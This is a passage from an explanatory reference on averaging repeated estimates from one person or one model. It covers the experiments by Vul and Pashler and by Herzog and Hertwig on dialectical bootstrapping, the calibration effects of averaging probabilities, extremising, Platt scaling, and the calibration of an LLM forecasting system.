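Vul and Pashler extended their result to more guesses by assuming that each further guess from the same person is worth a fixed fraction of a guess from someone else. On that assumption, enough guesses from one person would eventually match a large crowd. Rauhut and Lorenz tested the assumption with five guesses per person and found that the fraction fell from 0.10 when they averaged two guesses to 0.05 when they averaged five.

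In Fiechter and Kornell's asterisk-counting experiments, practice made people much more accurate but also made averaging less useful. Averaging could remove only a tenth as much squared error as it could for untrained people, too little to distinguish from zero. Trained people gave nearly the same answer each time, yet the average of unlimited guesses from one of them would still have been off by about 14%. Averaging across many trained people would have reduced that error to about 5%.

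### Forewarning and the kind of question

Vul and Pashler's participants didn't know that they would answer twice. Rauhut and Lorenz told theirs at the start that they would answer each question five times. The questions were about Swiss statistics, such as population density and the number of registered murders, and 48 people answered each. Averaging two guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.1 people, almost the same as Vul and Pashler found without a warning. This suggests that forewarning makes little difference, but the two experiments used different questions, and Rauhut and Lorenz had no unwarned group. They also paid for the accuracy of all five answers, which may have led people to hedge by spreading out their guesses.

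The benefit varied widely between questions. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 2.7 people for Switzerland's population density and 2.2 for the length of its border with Italy, but barely more than one for the growth of Zurich's population and for the number of murders. On one question about crime, the error of the average rose steadily as people added guesses. Repeated samples from a fixed set of beliefs can't produce such a rise, and Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that some people convinced themselves that their first answer was right or made wilder guesses as they went on.

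*Repeated judgment sampling* (Müller-Trede, 2011) compared three kinds of question. It analysed the answers of 74 students in Barcelona to 60 questions, 20 each about the years of historical events, percentages, and other quantities such as the distance from Barcelona to Hamburg. After an unrelated task, the students answered every question again, this time with Herzog and Hertwig's instruction to think about why the first estimate might be wrong. Averaging a student's two answers lowered the error by about 3% for years and 5% for percentages, and had no detectable effect for the other quantities. Averaging with another person's guess helped for all three.

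Müller-Trede suspected that averaging worked better for years and percentages because people know roughly where the answers must lie. To test this, he gave some participants a lower and an upper limit for each answer, but averaging still showed no gain for the other quantities. He suggests instead that people need to know something about a question for a second attempt to add anything new. Averaging did help the casino players estimate an open-ended quantity, but they could look at the container, and their sample was large enough to detect a gain that a study of 74 students might miss.

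People also don't necessarily average their estimates when given the choice. Müller-Trede showed 52 participants both of their earlier estimates and paid them for the accuracy of a third estimate. Only about a tenth consistently gave a third estimate close to the average of the first two. Over 30% of the third estimates fell outside the range of the first two, and the third estimates were not significantly more accurate than the first.

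### Is the second guess just a worse guess?

The second guesses were less accurate than the first in all six groups in the table of percentage questions. This helped Vul and Pashler show that people had not looked up the answers, but it also counts against their account, because two samples from the same beliefs should be equally accurate. Another explanation is that people give their best answer first and move away from it when told to give a different one.

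The two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the true answer is 50 and the first guess is 55. The average of the two guesses is closer to the truth than the first guess if the second falls between 35 and 55. If second guesses are fresh samples centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 10, this happens 62% of the time. If they are centred on the first guess with the same spread, it happens 48% of the time. In the second case, averaging also raises the expected squared error, because the second guess adds noise without cancelling any of the original error.

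One can test this by calculating which weight on the second guess would have minimized the error. The best weight is 50% if the second guess is as good a sample as the first, and zero if it is the first guess plus random movement. The errors in the table imply best weights of 33% to 45%, so the second guesses were somewhat worse but contained information that the first ones lacked. Equal weighting was still nearly as accurate as the best weighting. In Vul and Pashler's immediate group, equal weighting gave a squared error of 508, and the best weight of 38% would have lowered it only to 503.

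The gains look less dependable in *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021). The paper reports nine studies with 8,465 people, who mostly estimated how many survey respondents share a preference or habit. Among participants who simply guessed again, the first guess was more often closer to the truth in five studies and the second in one, with no clear difference in the other three. In six of the studies, the average was closer than the first guess between 47% and 55% of the time. These percentages don't measure how much closer the average was, so they could miss a benefit that comes mainly from improving very bad first guesses. Still, if each guess were a fresh sample, the average should have been closer more than half the time in every study. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that fresh sampling explains only some second guesses.

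In the study where second guesses did better, people predicted the winning margins of upcoming basketball games. The second guess was closer than the first to the betting market's prediction 62% of the time. First guesses were usually too extreme, and about 70% of second guesses moved towards a tie or past it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, a blog post about a survey of 6,942 readers, shows how small the benefit can be when the second guess is worse. Readers guessed twice at a distance that was actually 2,486 km. The typical error was 918 km for the first guess, 967 km for the second, 916 km for their ordinary average and 940 km for their geometric mean, which was therefore worse than the first guess. Pairing guesses from two different readers reduced the error to 714 km.

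The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Vul and Pashler, Steegen and colleagues, and Gaertig and Simmons all required the second guess to differ from the first, so participants could not repeat an answer they still thought was best. The casino players and the people who compared faces were free to repeat an answer, and their later answers were no worse than their first.

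## Dialectical bootstrapping: a second estimate that contradicts the first

People who simply guess again rely on mostly the same facts, so their second guess repeats much of the first one's error. Herzog and Hertwig designed dialectical bootstrapping to get a different second estimate straight away by having people argue against their first. "Dialectical" refers to Hegel's thesis, antithesis and synthesis, and "bootstrapping" to the tale of Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own bootstraps.

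### The procedure

The instructions adapt an older technique called "consider the opposite", in which people think of reasons why a judgment might be wrong. In an invented example, someone has to say when Isaac Newton published the *Principia*. The correct year is 1687.

1. They make a first estimate, 1647.
2. They assume that this estimate is off the mark.
3. They ask which of their assumptions could be wrong. They had pictured Newton as a contemporary of Galileo, but now they recall that he was still in his twenties during the Great Plague of 1665.
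4. They ask whether the first estimate was too high or too low. If Newton was that young in 1665, then 1647 is too early.
5. They make a second estimate, 1707.
6. The researcher averages the two, which gives 1677.

The first estimate was 40 years off, and the average was 10 years off. Herzog and Hertwig define accuracy gain as the reduction in error divided by the first estimate's error, so the gain here is 30/40, or 75%. The table shows the gain for this and other second estimates.

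| Second estimate | Average | Error of the average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1607 | 1627 | 60 years | −50% |
| 1647 (unchanged) | 1647 | 40 years | 0% |
| 1667 | 1657 | 30 years | 25% |
| 1707 | 1677 | 10 years | 75% |
| 1807 | 1727 | 40 years | 0% |

Any second estimate between 1647 and 1807 makes the average more accurate than the first estimate. That range is 160 years wide, four times the first estimate's error. If the first estimate had been five years off, the range would have been only 20 years wide, and a second estimate far from the first would probably have fallen outside it.

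### The 2009 experiment

Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, ten from each century from the 16th to the 19th. The first estimates were typically off by about 131 years. The students didn't know they would answer again. In the second round, 50 of them saw their first estimates and followed the dialectical instructions, while the other 51 simply estimated again without seeing their earlier answers.

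The researchers took each student's median gain over the 40 questions and averaged the middle 60% of these medians. For comparison, they averaged the first estimates of students in the dialectical group with those of other students.

| First estimate averaged with | Gain | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same student's repeated estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same student's dialectical estimate | 4.1% | 13.6% |
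| Another student's first estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Arguing against themselves thus gave the students a little over half the benefit of asking someone else. Among the 50 students in the dialectical group, accuracy rose for 36, fell for 12 and stayed the same for two.

The two groups also worked under different incentives. Accurate answers improved a student's chance of winning an iPod. In the dialectical group the better of the two estimates counted, so a bold second guess could not hurt a student's chances. In the control group, one of the two estimates, chosen at random, counted. To check whether this mattered, Herzog and Hertwig had another 50 students re-estimate under the dialectical group's rule. Their gain was only 0.7%, so the incentive does not explain the result.

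### The dispute over how to measure the gain

Four years later, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (White and Antonakis, 2013) reanalysed the same data and found no advantage for the dialectical instructions. Students in the control group had repeated their first answer on 20.2% of questions, compared with 0.7% in the dialectical group. A repeated answer has a gain of zero, and enough of them can make a student's median gain zero. This happened to 29 of the 51 control students and two of the 50 in the dialectical group.

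Suppose a student answers 40 questions twice and repeats eight answers. Averaging the two answers reduces the error on 18 of the other questions and increases it on 14. The eight repeated answers give gains of zero, which fall in the middle, so the median gain is zero. Now suppose the student has to change those eight answers too, and averaging then reduces the error on four and increases it by the same total amount on the other four. The total error hasn't changed, but the median gain is now positive because there are 22 gains and 18 losses. An instruction that only stopped people from repeating themselves could therefore appear to improve their accuracy.

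White and Antonakis instead compared the median error of each student's first answers with the median error of their averages. In the dialectical group the median error fell from 130.9 to 125.8 years, and in the control group from 130.5 to 125.4. The improvement was 5.1 years in both groups and in the extra control group. They tried five measures. The dialectical group did better on the three that took the median of question-by-question differences, but there was no reliable difference between the groups on the two that compared median errors. White and Antonakis suggest that people may sense when they can't improve on an answer, and leave it alone unless someone tells them to change it.

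Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the advantage depends on the measure but see no reason to prefer one that ignores repeated answers. They argue that people really are reluctant to change their minds, and that the rarity of repeated answers shows that the instructions overcame this reluctance.

That is a good reply if the aim is to get people to give different answers, but a weaker one if the aim is accuracy, because the median gain can rise while the total error stays the same. White and Antonakis's measure, the median error, gives little information about how large the worst errors are. Neither measure captures the mean error or the mean squared error, which matter more to someone scored on every answer. White and Antonakis avoided means because a few wild guesses would have dominated them. The 2009 data show that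 averaging helped in both groups and that the instructions produced more varied estimates, but they don't establish whether the extra variety reduced error.

### Averaging, or picking one estimate

Herzog and Hertwig's 2014 experiment is better evidence, because the answers were percentages, which can't be wildly wrong, and it measured the mean absolute error. In the experiment, 285 students answered 20 questions, such as what percentage of the world's adults can read and write. For the second estimate, one group simply estimated again and another followed the dialectical instructions. A third group also thought of reasons they might be wrong before entering their first estimate. At the end, all the students saw both their estimates and gave a final one.

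| Mean error in percentage points | First estimate | Second estimate | Average of the two | Student's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated | 18.70 | 19.88 | 18.64 | 18.93 |
| Dialectical second estimate | 18.51 | 19.56 | 18.16 | 18.34 |
| Reasons before both estimates | 16.98 | 17.97 | 16.64 | 17.19 |

The second estimates were about 6% worse than the first in every group. But the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth 22% of the time in the dialectical groups, compared with 14% in the plain re-estimation group. Averaging reduced the error by about 1.9% in the dialectical groups and had no clear effect in the plain re-estimation group. Herzog and Hertwig put the probability that the instructions increased the gain at 96%. The benefit is still small, about a third of a percentage point on an error of more than 18 points.

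Thinking of objections before the first estimate lowered its error by about 1.6 points, over four times as much as averaging did. Yet similar objections did not make the second estimates more accurate than the first. A likely reason is that the instructions asked students for their best answer the first time and for an alternative to that answer the second time. Someone with time for only one estimate should probably look for objections before making it.

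In every group, the students' final estimates were less accurate than a plain average of their first two. In the dialectical groups, 62% usually chose a final figure between the two, compared with 41% of those who had simply re-estimated. They weighted the two more equally when the gap was larger, as if hedging against a big mistake, but few usually gave them nearly equal weight. When students picked one estimate or gave a figure outside the range, only 42% of them did better than they would have by averaging.

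Herzog and Hertwig also used the PAR model to estimate how often a student would have to pick the more accurate set of estimates to beat averaging. After plain re-estimation, a typical student would have had to pick correctly somewhere between 60% and 80% of the time. After dialectical instructions, even a student who always picked correctly would not have beaten averaging. This applies when neither set is known to be biased. For example, people's first estimates of how long a project will take are usually too optimistic, so Herzog and Hertwig recommend using only the more realistic second estimate.

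One remaining difference between the groups was that only the dialectical students saw their first estimates while making the second. The researchers tested whether this mattered with another 100 people, who all simply estimated again, half of them with their first estimates on the screen. Seeing the first estimates didn't make people more likely to give a second estimate on the opposite side of the true value, or more likely to combine the two. The instructions are therefore the more likely cause of both effects.

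### Deciding whether the first guess was too high or too low

Step 4 of the procedure may do harm on its own. Gaertig and Simmons showed people their first guess and asked for a different one. A first guess might be that 42% of respondents were more interested in politics than sports. Half of the participants had to say, before guessing again, whether the true figure was more or less than their first guess. The table shows how often the average of the two guesses was closer to the truth than the first guess.

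| Study | Guessed again | Stated the direction, then guessed again |
|---|---|---|
| 1: preferences and habits | 51.1% | 46.5% |
| 2: the same, in a laboratory | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| 3: the same, with different payments | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| 4: the same, without payment for accuracy | 47.3% | 45.6% |
| 5: basketball margins | 54.8% | 50.4% |
| 6: true answers between 30% and 70% | 50.9% | 47.9% |
| 6: true answers below 20% or above 80% | 53.1% | 57.9% |

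The differences in studies 3 and 4 could be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent. Stating the direction made averaging less useful, except when the true answer was near an end of the scale.

The reason seems to be that the question pushed people away from the middle of the scale. In the first five studies, those who stated a direction moved further from the midpoint 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 29% to 45% for those who just guessed again. About three quarters of the first guesses were already too extreme, so moving further out was usually a mistake. It helped only when the true answer was more extreme than the first guess. For example, someone who guesses that 91% of people own a television may feel that this is a large share, say that the true figure is higher, and so move towards the correct answer of 95%.

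Gaertig and Simmons think that people decide whether the true figure is above or below their first guess by asking themselves whether the quantity is large or small, and choose more or less at random when it is neither. Asking instead whether the true figure was above or below 50% did no harm, so the problem seems to come from judging one's own earlier answer rather than from answering an extra question.

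These results are hard to reconcile with dialectical bootstrapping, as Gaertig and Simmons point out. Herzog and Hertwig's German instructions even told people to decide between "rather too high" and "rather too low", although they did not have to record their choice. One difference is that the dialectical instructions ask for reasons first. In the Newton example, remembering the plague shows the person that 1647 is too early. Without a new fact like that, the person has little basis for choosing a direction. This would explain why the question could be harmless in one procedure and harmful in the other, but neither team tested the full procedure with and without the question.

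The finding matters for stated probabilities because they also have a natural midpoint, at 50%. Asking an overconfident forecaster whether 80% was too high or too low could make the second forecast even more extreme.

### Answering as someone who disagrees

Another way to get a contrary estimate is to imagine another person's answer. Herzog and Hertwig had already found gains of similar size when people forecast a Swiss election from their own point of view and then from that of someone unlike them. In five experiments with 6,425 people, Van de Calseyde and Efendić averaged each person's first estimate with one made from the viewpoint of someone they often disagree with (*Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, 2022). These averages were more accurate than those that used an ordinary second guess. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom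 of Your 'Inner Crowd'* reports that imagining a like-minded friend did not help, which suggests that the disagreement mattered more than the change of viewpoint.

In *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* (2024), Fiechter disputes this result. An instruction may help on some questions and hurt on others, but the original analysis did not allow its effect to vary between questions. Each experiment had only six to twelve questions, so a few of them could account for the whole benefit. When Fiechter's reanalysis allowed for this variation, the overall benefit was no longer reliable.

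Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, responded by testing a much larger set of 120 questions, all with answers between 0% and 100%. In each of two experiments, about 1,200 people answered ten of the questions twice. For the second answer, some people guessed again and others answered as a friend with very different opinions would. The table gives the results in order of experiment.

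| | Own second guess | Disagreeing friend |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.74 and 0.77 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Estimates on opposite sides of the truth | 21% and 18% | 36% and 42% |
| Reduction in squared error from averaging | 57 and 44 | 77 and 73 |

Imagining the friend made the estimates far more independent, but the extra benefit to accuracy could easily have been due to chance in the first experiment and was only just distinguishable from zero in the second.

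A clearer pattern appeared when the researchers ranked the questions by difficulty, measured by the mean squared error of the first estimates. For every ten places toward the harder end, averaging with the friend's answer reduced squared error by a further 21 to 23 points, compared with about seven for an ordinary second guess. The friend's answer was much more useful on the hardest questions but made estimates worse on easy ones. The researchers found this pattern in the first experiment and predicted it in advance in the second, so it is probably not an accident of the analysis.

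The further off the first estimate is, the further the second can move in the right direction and still make the average more accurate than the first estimate alone. If the first estimate is 30 points off, a large move in the right direction is likely to help even if it overshoots. If the first estimate is only 3 points off, a move of more than 12 points makes the average worse than the first estimate, even in the right direction. Imagining a friend who disagrees produces large moves whether the first estimate is far off or close.

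This rule is useful only if people can tell which questions are hard for them. The researchers measured difficulty using the correct answers, and someone who is confidently wrong will think a hard question is easy. Outside disagreement may help in similar cases. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports that arguing with a chatbot helps when the original prediction was poor.

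### What a useful second estimate requires

Gomilsek and colleagues tested the dialectical instructions again in their study of animal facts. Some people followed the instructions, while a control group was free to keep or change their first estimates. Half of each group saw their earlier estimates. Counting ties as half, the average of the two estimates was closer to the truth than the first estimate about 52% of the time after the dialectical instructions and about 53% in the control group. The difference could easily be chance, so on this measure the instructions had no detectable advantage.

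For control participants who could see their first estimates, the average was exactly as accurate as the first estimate on about half of the questions, mostly because they had repeated their answer. When the accuracy differed, the average was better about 55% of the time. In the matching dialectical group, where people nearly always changed their answers, it was better about 52% of the time. This small difference is weak evidence for White and Antonakis's suggestion that people have some sense of which answers to keep.

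A third group had to think of two similar animals they knew well, estimate the same property for those, and use the results to revise their first estimate. For example, someone unsure how long a zebra's pregnancy lasts may know roughly how long a horse's does. Gomilsek and colleagues conclude that this worked better than considering the opposite. The instructions directed people to relevant knowledge without requiring them to reject their first answer.

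An instruction to disagree can make the second estimate worse. *From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a reanalysis of several experiments, found that dialectical instructions reduced the accuracy of people's estimates across the group, apparently by making them more biased, while plain re-estimation changed little. The dialectical instructions also spread the estimates out without improving their accuracy on average. These results are for the second estimates alone, so averaging them with the first could still have helped.

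Asking people to take a different viewpoint, without asking them to disagree with their first estimate, has had mixed results. *On an effective and efficient method* (2023) describes one such procedure, in which people make their second estimate from the general public's point of view. In the reanalysis, a similar instruction improved accuracy on one set of 20 questions but not on a related set of eight.

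Disagreement can improve an average without new knowledge if the estimates are pushed in opposite directions. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* (2024) proposes drawing half of a crowd towards a small number and the other half towards a large one, so that the resulting errors offset each other in the average. In dialectical bootstrapping, the first estimate answers a neutral question and only the second is pushed, so half of any error the push adds remains in the average.

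For averaging to help, the second estimate has to draw on something the first one missed without being much less accurate. The more their errors overlap, the closer the second has to come to the first in accuracy. Instructions to disagree can reduce the overlap but can't supply knowledge the person lacks.

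## What averaging does to probabilities

The experiments on dates and quantities measured how close an estimate came to the true value. Calibration is different because a probability also expresses how sure the forecaster is. Averaging the dates 1647 and 1707 gives 1677, which is no more cautious than either, but averaging 90% and 50% gives 70%, which is much more cautious than 90%. Across many questions, the averages are less spread out than the original probabilities. This helps an overconfident forecaster, whose probabilities are too extreme, but harms one who is already calibrated.

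### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 patches, half of which work. Each reviewer gives every patch either an 80% or a 20% chance of working, and each is perfectly calibrated. One runs tests and the other reads the code, so their mistakes are independent. Among working patches, and likewise among broken ones, each reviewer is equally likely to misjudge a patch whether or not the other did.

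| The two probabilities | Patches | Patches that work | Share that work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34 | 32 | 94% | 80% |
| 80% and 20% | 32 | 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34 | 2 | 6% | 20% |

When both reviewers give a patch an 80% chance of working, the average is also 80%, but 94% of such patches work. The averages have an ECE of 0.10, although each reviewer's ECE is zero. They are still better forecasts overall than either reviewer's, because they combine two people's information. AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.13. Replacing the averages with 94%, 50% and 6% would restore calibration and lower the Brier score further, to 0.12.

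Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays closer to the base rate than the combined information justifies.

For two equally weighted forecasts, the reason fits in a few lines. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The average's covariance with the outcome is therefore the mean of the two forecasts' variances. But the average itself varies less than that:

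variance of the average = mean of the two variances − ¼ × mean squared difference between the forecasts

Unless the two forecasts always agree, the variance of their average is smaller than its covariance with the outcome, so the average can't be calibrated. In the example, the covariance is 0.09 and the variance is 0.061, a ratio of 1.47, so the share of patches that work rises by 14.7 points for each 10-point rise in the average.

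Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, had already found the same problem with forecasts of quantities, where each expert gives a probability distribution instead of one number. Averaging two bell curves with different centres produces a wider curve. If the original curves had the right width, the new one is too wide, and the true value falls near its middle too often. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) adds that the further apart the forecasters' central estimates are, the greater the underconfidence.

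Hora also showed that averaging can improve calibration when the experts are overconfident, because their curves are too narrow. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that.

Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem assumes that each forecast is calibrated, which is rarely true of answers given under opposed framings. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities must average to the base rate, so if a favourable prompt produces answers 20 points higher on average than a critical one, at least one set of answers is miscalibrated. Averaging the two sets may then improve calibration by cancelling opposite biases, even though it also makes the forecasts less spread out.

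### Noise and overconfidence

Random noise can make a forecaster overconfident, and averaging corrects this. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of working for half of the patches and 30% for the other half, but the forecaster's stated probability is randomly 20 points too high or too low. The first half then get 90% or 50%, and the second half get 50% or 10%. Of the patches given a 90% chance, only 70% work, and of those given a 10% chance, 30% work. Averaging many answers about each patch brings the forecasts back to 70% and 30%, which are calibrated.

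Averaging affects noise and differences in information differently. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) tested this on people in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*. They predicted that when judges share the same information and differ only by noise, the average settles at a stable value, calibrated or not. When judges have independent information, they predicted that adding judges makes the average better at separating true statements from false ones, but also more underconfident.

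The researchers first reanalysed 60 Swedish students' answers to 120 questions about countries, such as which of two capitals is further north. They then ran an experiment in which 64 people in North Carolina gave the probability that statements about the populations of American cities were true. The table's last two columns show the parts of the Brier score that reflect calibration (lower is better) and discrimination (higher is better).

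| Questions | Answers averaged | Brier score | Squared calibration gap | Discrimination term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | one | 0.174 | 0.009 | 0.085 |
| Countries | six people's | 0.148 | 0.034 | 0.136 |
| Countries | 60 people's | 0.142 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| Cities | one | 0.252 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Cities | two from the same person | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Cities | two people's | 0.234 | 0.034 | 0.051 |
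| Cities | 64 people's | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Averaging made both groups' forecasts more cautious. The students were already well calibrated individually, so this made their calibration about six times worse. The people who judged cities were overconfident, so averaging all 64 of them made their calibration almost perfect.

The students' average was also more informative than its Brier score indicates. Perfect recalibration would lower the 60-person average's score from 0.142 to 0.086, but a single student's only from 0.174 to 0.165.

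A third dataset came from a task in which everyone had the same information. Twenty people learned to estimate whether a skeleton was male from a single number, the density of a bone substance. Their squared calibration gap stayed at 0.001 or below, whether the researchers averaged one person's answers or those of all 20 people.

### Averaging one person's own probabilities

In the city experiment, each person judged every statement twice in a session of about an hour. Averaging a person's two answers lowered the Brier score by 0.002, while averaging two people's answers lowered it by 0.018. Yet two answers from the same person were not much more correlated (0.66) than answers from different people (0.57). Ariely and colleagues suggest that one person's two answers differ only by noise, while two people's answers also reflect different knowledge.

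However, the gain of 0.002 looks too small. Averaging two answers lowers the Brier score by a quarter of their mean squared gap, which should be roughly 0.025 given a correlation of 0.66 and the standard deviation of 0.39 that the researchers report for individual judges. The published score for single answers may therefore not be comparable with the others. The two kinds of average can be compared without it, and their scores of 0.250 and 0.234 clearly favour asking a second person.

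Someone with two confidence ratings could also keep the higher one, on the theory that people are usually more confident when they are right. Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *How the "Wisdom of the Inner Crowd" Can Boost Accuracy*, compared this policy with averaging. Suppose someone chooses Sydney over Canberra as the capital of Australia, with 60% confidence the first time and 80% the second. The answer is wrong, so the average of 70% has a squared error of 0.49, and the higher rating has a squared error of 0.64. On a question the person gets right, the higher rating would have the smaller error.

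The researchers simulated questions with a 10% to 90% chance of a correct answer, and pairs of confidence ratings with correlations from 0 to 0.75. Averaging improved the ratings on every kind of question. Keeping the higher rating worked better than averaging only when people answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Averaging also worked better than keeping the higher rating in three sets of human data, where the median correlation between a person's two ratings ranged from 0.5 to 0.85. This advantage was large, between 0.67 and 1.44 standard deviations, but it doesn't show how much averaging improves on the first rating alone.

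Litvinova and colleagues recommend averaging because people usually can't tell which questions are misleading. The same reasoning applies to a programmer with a favourable and a critical review from one model. A programmer who always kept the higher probability would usually be keeping the one from the favourable review, which is a poor policy if the model tends to be overconfident about patches.

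### Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities

An alternative to the arithmetic mean is to convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), average those, and convert the result back. For 99% and 40%, the log-odds are 4.60 and −0.41. Their mean is 2.10, which corresponds to 89%, whereas the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 69.5%. The two methods differ much less for the programmer's answers of 80% and 40%, where averaging log-odds gives 62% and the arithmetic mean is 60%.

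Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds diverge near the ends of the scale because the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large in log-odds as the step from 50% to 91%. A nearly certain answer therefore dominates the log-odds average. An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds and would make the average 100% unless another answer was 0%, so Ariely and colleagues changed 0% and 100% to 2% and 98% before averaging log-odds. Anyone averaging the log-odds of a model's stated probabilities needs a similar limit.

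Log-odds averaging can also produce a worse Brier score than the mean score of the two answers, which the arithmetic mean never does. If the patch fails, answers of 99% and 40% score 0.98 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.57. The arithmetic mean of the answers scores 0.48, but the log-odds mean scores 0.79. If the patch works, the log-odds mean does better, scoring 0.01 to the arithmetic mean's 0.09. Log-odds averaging therefore gives better scores when the model's near-certainty is usually justified.

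In practice, the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds seems to matter little. Ariely and colleagues found essentially the same results with both methods, though they thought log-odds might be better for events with probabilities below 1%. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, an Overcoming Bias blog post, reports that the arithmetic mean beat the geometric mean and several averages based on odds when combining many people's probabilities.

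### When to extremise an average

Averages of calibrated forecasts are too cautious, so it can make sense to move them away from 50%, which is called extremising. The usual method multiplies the log-odds of the average by a factor *a*. If *a* is 2, an average of 80% becomes 94%, which is the right figure for the two independent reviewers.

The 94% comes from multiplying odds. Before anyone reviews a patch, the odds that it works are 1 to 1. The first reviewer's 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so that review multiplies the odds by 4. The second review is independent and multiplies them by 4 again, which makes 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both answers come from the same evidence under two framings, the second adds nothing, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the right probability is 80%.

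Most pairs of answers are partly correlated. Suppose each review produces a score that is normally distributed around one value for working patches and another for broken ones, and that both reviews are equally informative. If their errors have correlation ρ, the correct multiplier for the mean log-odds is 2/(1+ρ), which is the effective number of independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 1.11, and two answers of 80% combine to only 82%.

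The right way to combine probabilities also depends on the starting probability. Suppose only 20% of patches work, and two independent reviews each raise the probability to 50%. Each review multiplies the odds by 4, so together they raise the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, or 80%. Extremising would leave the average at 50%. If instead 80% of patches work, two reviewers who both answer 80% may have learned nothing about the patch in question, in which case raising their average to 94% would be a mistake.

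Ariely and colleagues advise moving the average probability considerably closer to 0 or 1 when the experts' information overlaps only mildly, and staying near the average when it overlaps heavily. Two prompts to one model about the same patch usually overlap heavily. A request to find bugs may turn up something new, but the model is still reading the same code with the same knowledge. If the programmer has a reason to extremise the average, the more likely one is that the model's individual answers are too cautious, and only a record of outcomes can show whether they are.

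### Recalibration with Platt scaling

Platt scaling uses such a record to correct a forecaster's probabilities. It replaces a stated probability p with

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(p/(1−p)) + b)))

where a and b are the values that best fit past outcomes. If a is above 1, the curve spreads the forecasts out, and if it is between 0 and 1, it pulls them together. The value of b shifts all of them up or down. With b set to zero and a above 1, this is the same as extremising.

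For the inflated forecaster from the first table in this reference, the best values are a = 1.50 and b = −3.04. They turn 95% into 80% and 75% into 20%, matching the share of patches that worked at each forecast. ECE falls from 0.35 to zero, and the Brier score falls from 0.32 to 0.16. AUROC stays at 0.80 because Platt scaling with a positive a doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so it can't improve discrimination.

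Platt scaling also needs labelled outcomes, meaning past questions with known answers. A programmer with a few hundred tested patches can fit the curve to the answers from a single prompt, so recalibration is a natural alternative to adding a critical prompt. The programmer can also average first and then recalibrate. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend that order because an average needs recalibration even when the individual forecasts don't. Their own method uses a different curve, based on the beta distribution. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that the symmetric form of this curve raises averages that are already above 50% and lowers those below, and that fitting it also requires past outcomes.

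### Do language-model forecasts need extremising?

The best evidence comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater for forecasting world events. Several copies of a model search the news separately and each give a probability. The researchers found that the model hedged towards 50%. When asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month, for example, it calculated from the record's history that the chance of surviving any given week was above 99%, but cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Alur and colleagues think this caution probably comes from training on human feedback, and found that changing the prompt did little to remove it.

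They tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions that people had also answered.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average, with log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average, with Platt scaling fitted to the same set of questions | 0.1071 |
| Average, with Platt scaling fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

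Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 0.0042, and multiplying the log-odds of the average by √3 (about 1.73) lowered it by a further 0.0064. The multiplier came from earlier theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden, so the researchers did not have to fit it. Extremising forecasts this way doesn't change their order, so the further gain must have come from calibration. Averaging the log-odds first and then multiplying by √3 gave a slightly worse Brier score, 0.1085.

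These averages needed extremising, but hedging may not be the only reason. Each run did its own search, so the runs had partly different information, and averaging them would have produced some underconfidence even if each run had been calibrated. The experiment applied the corrections only to the average, so it can't separate the two causes. Extremising also helped the human comparison group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The best multiplier was 1.72 for their median forecast and 2.27 for the full AIA system.

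Platt scaling improved forecasts about half as much when it was fitted to a different set of questions as when it was fitted to the same set. Extremising also makes a forecast worse whenever it is on the wrong side of 50%, so it relies on the model being right more often than not. The system ran on OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, and newer models may hedge more or less.

A model can also be too cautious about world events and overconfident about its own work. If the programmer applied the same √3 multiplier to the inflated forecaster's probabilities, 95% would become 99.4% and 75% would become 87%. The Brier score would rise from 0.32 to 0.40.

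## Averaging repeated answers from one model

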